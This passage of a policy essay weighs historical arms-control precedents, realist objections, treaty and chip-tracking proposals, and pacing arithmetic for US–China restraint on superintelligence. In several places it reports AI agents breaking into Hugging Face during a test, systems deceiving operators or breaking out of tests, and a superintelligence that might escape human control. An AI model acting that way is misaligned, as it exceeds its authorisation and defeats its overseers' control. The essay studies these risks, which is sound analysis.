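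Risse-Kappen agrees that economic decline created a need for change, but not that it determined which change. Gorbachev's predecessors faced much the same economic trouble, yet they first responded to the Western build-up by leaving the talks and deploying more weapons. Some Soviet reformers said that Reagan's build-up had made their work harder, because conservatives used it to argue for more arms. China's leaders responded to a similar crisis with economic reform but kept the repressive state. Even the zero option came partly from Germany's Social Democrats, who had promoted it in 1979.

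His argument explains the content of Soviet policy better than the pressure argument does. But it doesn't show that the treaty would have happened without the NATO missiles, whose removal Gorbachev got in return for giving up his own. It was also safe for Gorbachev to retreat partly because the Soviet Union still had enough warheads to annihilate the United States, which made it too risky for the West to exploit his concessions. Palme's commission wanted common security to replace nuclear deterrence, but the idea had its greatest success while deterrence was still in place.

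Washington never adopted the idea. Barry Blechman, an American expert on the commission's staff, remembers that arms control groups liked the report but the media and politicians mostly did not. The Olof Palme International Center admits that governments have mostly not acted on the commission's recommendations. In January 2022 the leaders of the five main nuclear powers, including Vladimir Putin, repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and backed the invasion with nuclear threats. A leader can believe that nobody can win a nuclear war and still use other people's fear of one to protect a conventional invasion.

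The 2022 report, published that spring, set out six new principles. One of them calls for international law to cover new military technologies, including AI. The recommendations would ban autonomous weapons and automated nuclear command systems. They treat AI as a weapon that governments might misuse and do not address loss of control over AI.

### Promises and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, proposes the least demanding form of restraint. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* responds to the idea that the United States and China should deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects they see as dangerous. He argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because each side could retaliate, and that a standing threat to attack laboratories first would reverse that logic.

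Under Mazarr's plan, the two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. To support this promise, they would be open about their own policies and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design a disease. American intelligence agencies would watch foreign AI progress closely to make officials less likely to panic over a rumour. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Most important, it would make itself hard to hurt by protecting power grids and computer networks, training people to cope with disruption, and hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI facilities.

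Mazarr admits that the promises alone would be too weak. But a country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to start a war to prevent it, even if the promises failed. The plan therefore doesn't need much trust, and one country can begin without the other.

Mazarr's resilience plan depends on superintelligence arriving slowly. He expects thousands of small steps, with AI far ahead in some fields and lagging in others, so that no one could gain total dominance at any single moment. If he is wrong, resilience may not help much. He also concedes that leaders who merely believed in a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief. Of the plans discussed here, this one does the least about loss of control, since both governments would go on building more capable systems to keep up with each other. Hiding and dispersing data centres would also make them much harder for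 foreign inspectors to find if the two countries later wanted a treaty.

### Pushing a rival into cooperation

In the 1980s, European peace researchers developed a companion idea to common security called non-offensive defence. Countries would rebuild their armies so that they could repel an invasion but not carry one out. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, describes something similar in *Coercive Cooperation*. He expects advanced AI to let countries build defensive weapons in huge numbers and develop ways to prove to each other that the weapons are only defensive. Both sides could then be secure and rich.

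Drexler gives each side 95 points if both cooperate. If only one tries to dominate, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both try, either could end up anywhere between those extremes. He thinks governments enter an arms race because they believe cooperation is impossible and refuse to be the loser.

Drexler wants a government that sees the better outcome to put pressure on one that doesn't. This is an unusual kind of coercion, because the target would gain by giving in. He borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which is a promise to punish that the other side may doubt, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. An American president could warn Beijing that an unrestrained AI race might destroy both countries, which would be more believable and less insulting than a threat. Some Chinese officials would probably agree already, and the pressure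 would help them win arguments at home. Drexler adds that defence companies and intelligence agencies would have plenty of work designing and checking the new systems, so they would have less reason to resist than under a treaty that closed them down.

Under Drexler's numbers, a government sure of its rival's cooperation has a small incentive to cheat, because it could gain five points by trying to dominate its rival. Suppose that a cheat who is caught falls back into an arms race with even odds of winning and losing, worth zero on average. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent. The Palme Commission's members similarly believed that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the result depends on Drexler's assumption that AI will make everyone so rich that victory adds almost nothing. He notes that the figures may undervalue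 "the joys of crushing an adversary".

The larger difficulty is that Drexler assumes superintelligent AI that people can steer, without which there are no mass-produced defences. His plan therefore addresses the fear of a rival but not the fear that nobody can control the technology. It may also be too hopeful about defence. Attackers may benefit from a new technology before anyone has built protection against it, and biological weapons may stay easier to use than to stop.

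### A treaty to stop building

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, want to halt the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes in detail how to do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

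The agreement would work mainly by limiting the computation used to train AI models, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers could not train any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² they would need neither. These limits are low; DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose them because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and guessing too high would be much worse than guessing too low.

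Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. To track chips already in use, it would combine sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

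Sixteen might be a sensible number because a hidden cluster of that many H100s could break the rules only very slowly. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who linked many such clusters together could go faster.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a model that once needed the maximum 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²², the level below which nobody checks. The coalition would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few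 enough for governments to keep track of through interviews and whistleblowers. Research on specific uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

Tracking scientists to find out what they are thinking about is the most objectionable part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they don't like it either. A government could easily abuse this power, but they answer that a private company with a controllable superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They are also willing to have the United States give up its lead, to risk inspectors stealing secrets, and to forgo whatever benefits the banned models would have brought.

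Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because a few months' lead could bring dominance and so make cheating irresistible. This objection has some force here, since the chips would still exist and a country that openly broke the agreement could start training at once. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue benefiting from current AI, and they rely on fast detection. The responses to a violation begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt the project. The two superpowers would act together against a small country, but if one of them cheated, the other would face the same dangerous choice about sabotage that Mazarr hopes to avoid.

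A government would cheat only if it also believed it could control what it built. Katzke and Futerman's point that imperfect inspections may be enough therefore holds for governments that fear losing control of a superintelligence. A government that expects to keep control has a strong reason to cheat, and stopping it would depend entirely on good inspections.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign a treaty limiting AI training. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as negotiators did in the Cold War, but they also warn against waiting. Once someone has trained a system that can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people use AI. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun, so a treaty on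 training alone may already be nearly out of date.

A short forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, proposes a joint programme instead, in which countries would build advanced AI together under international oversight. Each government would know what the other was doing because its own people would be working on the project. But a joint programme could lose control of its AI as easily as a national one. Scher and colleagues would allow such a project only at the end of the halt, once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

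### Finding an Arbatov

The closest AI equivalent to the Palme Commission is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, though nobody has yet assembled a commission of former ministers from both rivals. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines. For example, no AI system should help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists from the rival countries can evidently agree on what the danger is, but the participants did not settle how to verify compliance and had no power to commit their governments.

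Risse-Kappen's account of the 1980s suggests how such meetings might matter. Foreign ideas quickly influenced policy in Moscow because a few people made the decisions and one of them was receptive. In Washington, outsiders could easily get a hearing but struggled to build lasting coalitions. If the comparison holds, Chinese scientists with access to the leadership could change policy faster than their American colleagues, but only if the leaders wanted to listen. This inference is tentative because it rests on three countries and one exceptional Soviet leader.

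### When one's own project is the danger

Cold War governments feared their rivals' weapons but felt safer with their own. They worried about accidents and unauthorised launches at home, and members of the Palme Commission discussed both, but nobody expected a missile to act against its owner, as a misaligned AI might.

The case for restraint is stronger with AI than it was with nuclear arms in 1982. An American president who scrapped missiles unilaterally would still have faced the Soviet ones, but a president who stops an American project to build an AI that might escape control immediately removes one source of danger, whatever China does. That is why, in the earlier worked example, a country with little enmity toward its rival did best by being careful even when the rival raced.

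It also makes the danger harder to see. Intelligence agencies study foreign weapons, and no general staff has a department that treats its own country's laboratories as a threat. The people who know most about the risk usually work for the companies that create it. Everyone who argued about nuclear war also had the example of Hiroshima, while the evidence that people could lose control of AI consists of theory, laboratory tests and some alarming incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. An optimist can treat these incidents as faults that engineers will fix.

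Palme's argument depended on neither superpower being able to escape its vulnerability, so the commission wanted to keep the treaty limiting missile defences. A leader who believed in a shield might think he could be safe alone. Reagan did believe in one, and his talks with Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986 broke down over it when they were close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. Similarly, a government today that is confident its own engineers can control superintelligence stops seeing it as a danger shared with its rival and sees it again as a prize it can win.

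A missile shield is a physical thing that opponents can test and physicists can criticise in public, as many did. Outsiders know much less about how well a laboratory controls its models. The Palme Commission recommended that rivals exchange information about their forces to reduce suspicion. For AI, reports of systems that deceived their operators or broke out of a test would be more useful than lists of chips. American officials might discount such a report from an American company that wanted to keep training, or from a critic who wanted it to stop. They would probably believe a report that a Chinese model had escaped from its makers, and could then ask whether American laboratories used the same methods.

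## Realist objections to a shared human problem

American officials mostly ignored the Palme Commission, as realist scholars would have predicted. Realists assume that states are the main actors in international politics and that no government stands above them, a condition they call anarchy. Since nobody will rescue a state that loses a war, its leaders must protect it themselves, so they closely watch how strong other states are.

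Most realists accept that rivals can share a danger, but they doubt that this changes much. They argue that people who speak for humanity often have interests of their own, that no one can enforce a promise between great powers, and that each power worries the other will get more out of a deal. Realists can also point to a long record of governments putting rivalry ahead of dealing with common dangers.

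### Who speaks for humanity?

E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, published *The Twenty Years' Crisis* in 1939, when the League of Nations had plainly failed. He attacked the belief that the true interests of all nations are in harmony. Carr thought that dominant groups usually confuse their own interest with the general one, often sincerely. The British, for example, had recommended free trade to everyone when their factories were the most productive in the world. Nearly every government wanted peace, but satisfied countries wanted to keep the existing order without having to fight for it, and dissatisfied ones wanted to change it without a war.

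American and Chinese officials could agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and still disagree about the main terms of a treaty. The Americans might want to avoid catastrophe while keeping their lead, and the Chinese might want to catch up first.

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, was harsher. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932) he adapted a line from the French anarchist Proudhon: "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". Schmitt warned that a state that fights in humanity's name denies that its enemy is part of humanity, and may then feel free to do anything to that enemy. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could lead governments to sabotage a violator's AI project on behalf of the human race, which is the kind of action Schmitt had in mind. But the Nazis, whom he joined, show that leaders who speak only for their nation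 can be far worse.

Some Chinese commentators already interpret American talk of slowing AI down as Carr would have. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI are trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. A state outlet has its own reasons to print this view, but Chinese officials may well believe it.

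The suspicion applies to the rivalry frame too. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) points out that AI companies could gain from safety rules that burden smaller competitors, while defence contractors gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race to superintelligence. Lindsay, who teaches international security at Georgia Tech, thinks the chance of AGI by 2041 is roughly zero, so he is dismissive of both frames.

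However, a speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a danger is real. A tobacco company would have profited from a scare about a rival's cigarettes, but those cigarettes would still have caused cancer. Carr's argument is more useful as a reason to ask what the proposer of a plan would have to give up. Carr himself wrote that consistent realism leaves people without a goal or a ground for action, and that political thought also needs some utopia.

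### Nobody to enforce the promise

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, is the best-known living realist. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he assumes that states live in anarchy and that great powers can always hurt each other, can never be certain of each other's intentions, want above all to survive, and act rationally. He concludes that they will fear each other and seek as much power as they can get, since the strongest state is the safest. He calls this theory offensive realism.

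Mearsheimer had already used similar reasoning against treaties in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, an essay from the winter of 1994–95. A country cheated in a trade deal can retaliate the following year, but one cheated in an arms deal may lose a war before it can retaliate. Governments therefore need much more confidence to sign an arms treaty than a trade agreement.

The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports him. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The 1987 missile treaty, which had inspectors, worked much better for three decades.

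Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 book chapter on global hegemony. Mearsheimer had thought it almost impossible for a state without clear nuclear superiority to dominate the world, because armies struggle to cross oceans. Superintelligence might remove that obstacle. Drawing on Tinnirello, Rendall and colleagues say that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top instead.

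As Katzke and Futerman point out, that addition weakens the argument about cheating for any government that fears losing control. Mearsheimer's objection remains strong for a government that trusts its own engineers, or suspects that its rival trusts its own.

### The gap between gains

Even if nobody cheated, there would still be a problem. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that a government may refuse a deal from which it would gain, because its rival would gain more and could later use the difference against it. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

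U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k, which is always above zero, is the weight it puts on the gap between them. Suppose that an AI agreement is worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China. American satisfaction is 1 if k is 1, 0 if k is 2, and −1 if k is 3. At k = 3, Washington turns down an agreement that would have left it better off than before.

Grieco expected k to be lower between allies, and higher between old enemies or where gains affect military power. He thought it never reached zero, because a friend may later become an enemy.

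If both countries suffer a catastrophe worth −100 to each, the gap W − V is zero, so U is −100 whether k is 1 or 1,000. A government that cares intensely about its relative position has as much reason to avoid that outcome as one that doesn't care about its position. So Grieco's argument gives no reason to doubt that rivals want to avoid a disaster that would be equally bad for both.

It does give a reason to doubt that they will agree on how. Suppose a treaty would remove a 10 per cent chance of the catastrophe, which is worth 10 to each country. In return, the United States must give up a lead, which is a loss of 4 for it and a gain of 3 for China. The treaty is then worth 6 to the Americans and 13 to the Chinese. The gap is 7, so American satisfaction is 6 − 7k, which is negative once k passes 0.86. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent, the Americans would accept the same terms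 until k reached about 6.6. Greater fear of the shared danger therefore makes agreement easier. Better terms would too, and if the two sides could split the losses evenly, k would stop mattering.

Splitting the gains and losses from cooperation evenly is hard, because the two governments may measure from different starting points. A treaty that froze AI as it is today would look neutral to Americans who compare it with the present, but Chinese officials who expected to catch up within two years would count the missed chance as a loss.

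Leaders may also doubt that a catastrophe would harm all countries equally. In Moscow in 1957, Mao Zedong told other communist leaders that if nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the world would become socialist. The prospect of an AI disaster that wrecked the most computerised economies first might tempt a leader to reason the same way, but the prospect of human extinction would not.

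Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, and that this effect fades quickly as others join. When there are only two, anything one gains on the other is the other's loss, but when there are more, two countries that cooperate both pull ahead of those that don't. For example, the agreement might be worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China, as before, while a third country of equal weight gains nothing. If the Americans compare themselves with the average of the other two, which is 1.5, their satisfaction rises from −1 to 3.5, even at k = 3.

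The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, which makes them close to the hardest case for cooperation. Stronger AI programmes in Europe, India or the Gulf might make each of them less anxious about the other, but they would also increase the number of developers who could lose control of a system.

Robert Powell argued in a 1991 article on absolute and relative gains that states mind the other side gaining more only when it could profitably use the gap to attack them. Nuclear deterrence makes such an attack very dangerous for the attacker, which should make states less concerned about relative gains. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would make attacking much less dangerous again, so officials who believe in such an advantage have a stronger realist reason to refuse uneven deals than officials who doubt it.

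### The atomic precedent

Governments have tried before to treat a new technology as a danger to all humanity. In March 1946, a committee whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant, so that any such plant run by a nation would be evidence of cheating. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations that June, telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". At the time, only the United States had the bomb.

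Baruch had added that no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and discussing controls afterwards. Either order required one side to trust the other during the transition. Two weeks after Gromyko spoke, the Americans tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, and Soviet scientists were already working on their own. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect over Soviet opposition.

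Two studies Hatz reviewed explain the failure differently. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, at RAND, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and they doubt that any proposal that locks in one country's advantage will look fair to its rivals. Grieco's formula leads to the same conclusion. Both countries would have escaped a nuclear war, but the Americans would have kept their bombs during the transition and their knowledge afterwards. Better terms might not have saved the plan, though, since Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered.

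Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because he would offer it only when American victory was certain.

Baruch's attempt is an example of what political scientists call macrosecuritisation, which means presenting something as a threat to all humanity to justify emergency measures across rival states. In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Nathan Sears argued that the success of such attempts depends on whether the great powers treat a danger as a threat to humanity or to the nation, and that rivalry pushes them toward the nation. They then see the atomic bomb less as a weapon that might end civilisation than as one their rival must not be alone in having.

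Matthew Rendall's article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) draws on the same history. Lock-in means that a technology becomes harder to give up as institutions and habits grow around it. Within a few years of 1946, both superpowers had weapons laboratories, bomber crews and war plans that depended on nuclear arms. Companies and armies are now similarly building AI into their work, which is a reason to think that restraint gets harder with each year of delay.

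The superpowers did cooperate against some shared dangers. A Soviet health official proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox in 1958, an American led the main campaign, and by 1980 the disease was gone. Both superpowers also joined the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. But neither government had to give up a weapon, and companies soon found substitutes for the chemicals that damage ozone. AI is more like atomic energy than like those chemicals, because the systems that might escape control are also the ones that might bring military power.

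Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the balance of power had changed, when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

### Realists who expect cooperation

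Several scholars accept most of the realist premises but draw more hopeful conclusions from them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that states can protect themselves without frightening anyone if defence is easier than attack and rivals can tell the two apart, but that even peaceful states will arm in a hurry if attack is easier and looks the same as defence.

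AI does badly on the second question, because a model that finds software weaknesses can be used to repair or exploit them, and nobody outside the data centre can see which. Safety work is sometimes easier to recognise, since a rival can read a published test or method of control. But sharing gets harder as the technology gets more complicated. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, in which complex safety technologies required engineers to work closely together and trust each other, because each side risked exposing secrets.

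In *Realists as Optimists*, published in the same issue of *International Security* as Mearsheimer's essay on institutions, Charles Glaser agrees that states must rely on themselves but denies that this always means competing. A government that signs a treaty risks being cheated, and one that refuses risks an arms race that it may lose or that may frighten its rival into attacking. Mearsheimer emphasises the first risk, but Glaser thinks a prudent government must compare the two. Sometimes restraint is the safer choice, and it can also show peaceful intentions if an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating it. His view fits AI well, because haste adds the danger of losing control to the usual risks of an arms race. But his argument shows only that cooperation can be prudent, and a government that thinks haste adds little danger could use the same reasoning to justify racing.

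John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, argued in *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) that people had obeyed states because states protected them behind defended borders. Nuclear missiles could now reach anyone, so Herz concluded that no state could protect its people in that way any longer and that each government's interest in its own survival pointed toward an interest in everyone's. In 1968 he conceded that the territorial state was proving more durable than he had expected. People continued to rely on their states even though those states could no longer keep missiles out.

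In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that whether anarchy is bearable in a given period depends on how much harm people can do to each other and how fast. Europeans and Chinese could ignore each other in the year 1000, but nuclear powers cannot. At that level of danger, he argues, security requires governments to restrain each other without handing all power to a world state, which could itself become a tyranny. He and Devanshu Singh have since applied the idea to superintelligence, which they write "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

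Herz and Deudney make a strong case about what states need, and it is compatible with Sears's evidence about what states do. The nuclear powers have gone eighty years without the restraints Deudney recommends.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

American officials who oppose slowing down usually argue more simply that a country that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts." He assumes that China would keep its pace if America slowed.

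In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tested that assumption. It examined pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up, and concluded that the United States could probably do it alone without losing its lead. Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind the best American ones, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

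The estimate of the present gap comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by their public release dates. ChinaTalk's writer would add two months because American companies wait longer to release their best models. The larger figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training on American models' answers. The writer suspects that the benefit of following is larger, because laboratories that trail by a few months can also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that have already worked, and sometimes steal them.

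If much of China's speed comes from drafting, then China slows when America does. The other half of the argument concerns computing power. Each further step in AI ability takes several times more computation than the last, so a laboratory that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its lead. If a 16-to-1 advantage is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, and a rough calculation is possible:

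| American computing power kept | Advantage over Chinese laboratories | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

The last column is pessimistic, and the truth probably lies between it and the column to its left, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Either way, American companies could give up half their computing power and stay ahead, but they would have much less room for mistakes. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the US could pace the frontier and keep its lead, but he puts the American advantage at 9 to 1. By the same arithmetic, that gives a lead of only about ten months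 before accounting for drafting.

These numbers are less certain than they look. ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a good deal. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi K3 model, denies that its gains came from distillation and credits changes in the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Chinese industry uses distillation widely, but mostly to preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models; distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does.

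The gap may also be smaller than average in the areas that matter most. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States, and has gained most from following behind it, in models that write software on their own. Those models could speed up AI research and cyberattacks. Still, Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

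How much pacing would shorten America's lead depends on how much China relies on drafting. Anthropic and OpenAI say that new safeguards have sharply reduced what outsiders can extract from their models. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind, but any progress it still makes will be its own and will not slow when America does. America's lead would then be longer, but each month of restraint would shorten it by a full month. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), who favour pacing, distinguish what Chinese companies can do by themselves from what they get from the United States. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, and they focus especially on distillation because it is a large source of Chinese progress that Americans can do something about.

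Chips also give the United States an advantage over China. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Zhipu's next model was already late, and a person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that losing all foreign computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year, as VOA reports. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months.

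But the calculation that suggests the United States would lose little through restraint also makes these controls look less effective. If China lost a quarter of its computing power, the American lead would grow by less than a month and a half. Companies that depend on foreign data centres would be hurt much more than average, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

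Parrack considers whether, under pacing, China might pool its computing power while American companies could not, the export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Lu found no sign that Beijing was pooling chips in the spring of 2026, but it might start if it saw the United States slow down. Chinese experts describe the measures that make pacing safe for the United States as containment. When American officials reassure Congress that a slowdown will keep China behind, they give Beijing a reason to reject any slowdown of its own.

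ChinaTalk also considers a milder policy, in which American companies would keep building but hold each new model back for perhaps six more months of testing. Chinese laboratories would then wait six more months for something to copy, so the gap might stay the same or widen. But ideas would still get out. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop rivals from following closely. Chinese officials would also know less about what American companies had, which could lead them to assume the worst.

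Delaying a model's release does little to prevent loss of control, because the company would keep using its most capable systems internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a later release date would not have stopped them.

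## Misaligned AI as the enemy

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without orders from the US or Chinese government. Some people who want the two governments to cooperate take such incidents as a sign that the United States and China now share an enemy, AI itself. They keep the older idea of winning as defeating an opponent that resists, but put Americans and Chinese on the same side.

### An alien threat

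On 21 September 1987 Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly that he occasionally thought how quickly the world's differences would vanish if people faced "an alien threat from outside this world". Those who quote the remark usually stop there. In the full text from the Reagan Library (1987), he then asks whether an alien force is not already among us, and says that force is war and the threat of war. The Palme Commission held a similar view, that the danger rivals share is the war they might fight with each other. In the same speech Reagan told the Soviet Union to leave Afghanistan, and announced that the two governments, without a common outside enemy, had agreed in principle on the missile treaty they signed that December.

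In September 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, used the first half of Reagan's thought at a film festival in Colorado. International Business Times' *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here'* reports that he recalled films in which China and the United States unite against invaders, and said the aliens had now arrived, as an intelligence whose motives we can't understand. He argued that China wants AI-enabled cyberattacks, new bioweapons and a loss of control no more than America does, so the two countries could agree to hold AI at roughly its present level. Another speaker, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, pointed out that people were making this alien themselves, and Gates nodded. Unlike the invaders in films, AI will become more powerful only if companies keep building it.

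The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman titled a May 2026 column "The US and China Have a Common Foe". In *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI*, written just before Trump and Xi Jinping met that September, he says that AI is "beginning to manifest a will of its own". He wants the two countries to start by defending water systems, power grids and the internet together, then to agree on guardrails while they go on competing. The foe he describes includes people, since he also worries about rogue actors who get hold of AI.

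Some Chinese commentators accept the idea that AI creates common enemies for China and the United States, but add conditions or enemies of their own. Ding Gang, a senior editor at the People's Daily, agreed in the Global Times that these enemies include scammers, hackers and models that could spin out of control, but he thinks Washington must first treat China as an equal. Another Global Times article, *Two common enemies of China and the US*, endorsed Friedman's May column and proposed Taiwanese independence as a second common enemy.

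The United States and China don't agree about the danger from AI either. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. But in an essay that September, his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability first, and cyber threats second. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. Nine days after Chen's essay appeared, Trump mocked people who think "that robots are going to attack us" in his own speech at the UN, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. A columnist in the Hindustan Times thought that calls for the two powers to manage AI jointly echoed Reagan's remark, and saw little evidence that China accepted the idea.

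### A common enemy or a common task

In a 1949 experiment at a boys' summer camp, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif tried to reconcile hostile groups by uniting them against another group. It worked, but in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif rejects the method because an alliance against a third party ends in a bigger and more destructive fight.

In 1954 he looked for something better in the Robbers Cave experiment, held in Oklahoma with 22 boys, according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. The boys were eleven or twelve, did well at school, came from stable families of similar background, and had never met. In the first of three stages that Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) describe in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, the researchers kept two groups apart while each developed its own leaders and customs. In the second, they held a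 tournament in which one group could win the prizes only if the other lost. The groups called each other names, fought, raided each other's cabins and eventually wanted nothing to do with each other, while each became more united.

In the last stage, the researchers first had the groups eat and watch films together, but the boys traded insults. Then the researchers created problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, the camp could afford a popular film only if both groups paid, and the one vehicle that could fetch food broke down when everyone was hungry. The boys worked together, and after several such tasks they thought better of each other and chose more friends from the other group.

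Sherif called these superordinate goals. A common enemy unites people only while it seems dangerous, as the United States and the Soviet Union found after defeating Germany. People who share a task need no enemy, and they learn what to expect of each other by working together. Ding similarly recommends that China and the United States work together on specific matters, such as testing models for safety and fighting cybercrime, because each completed item would add to their trust.

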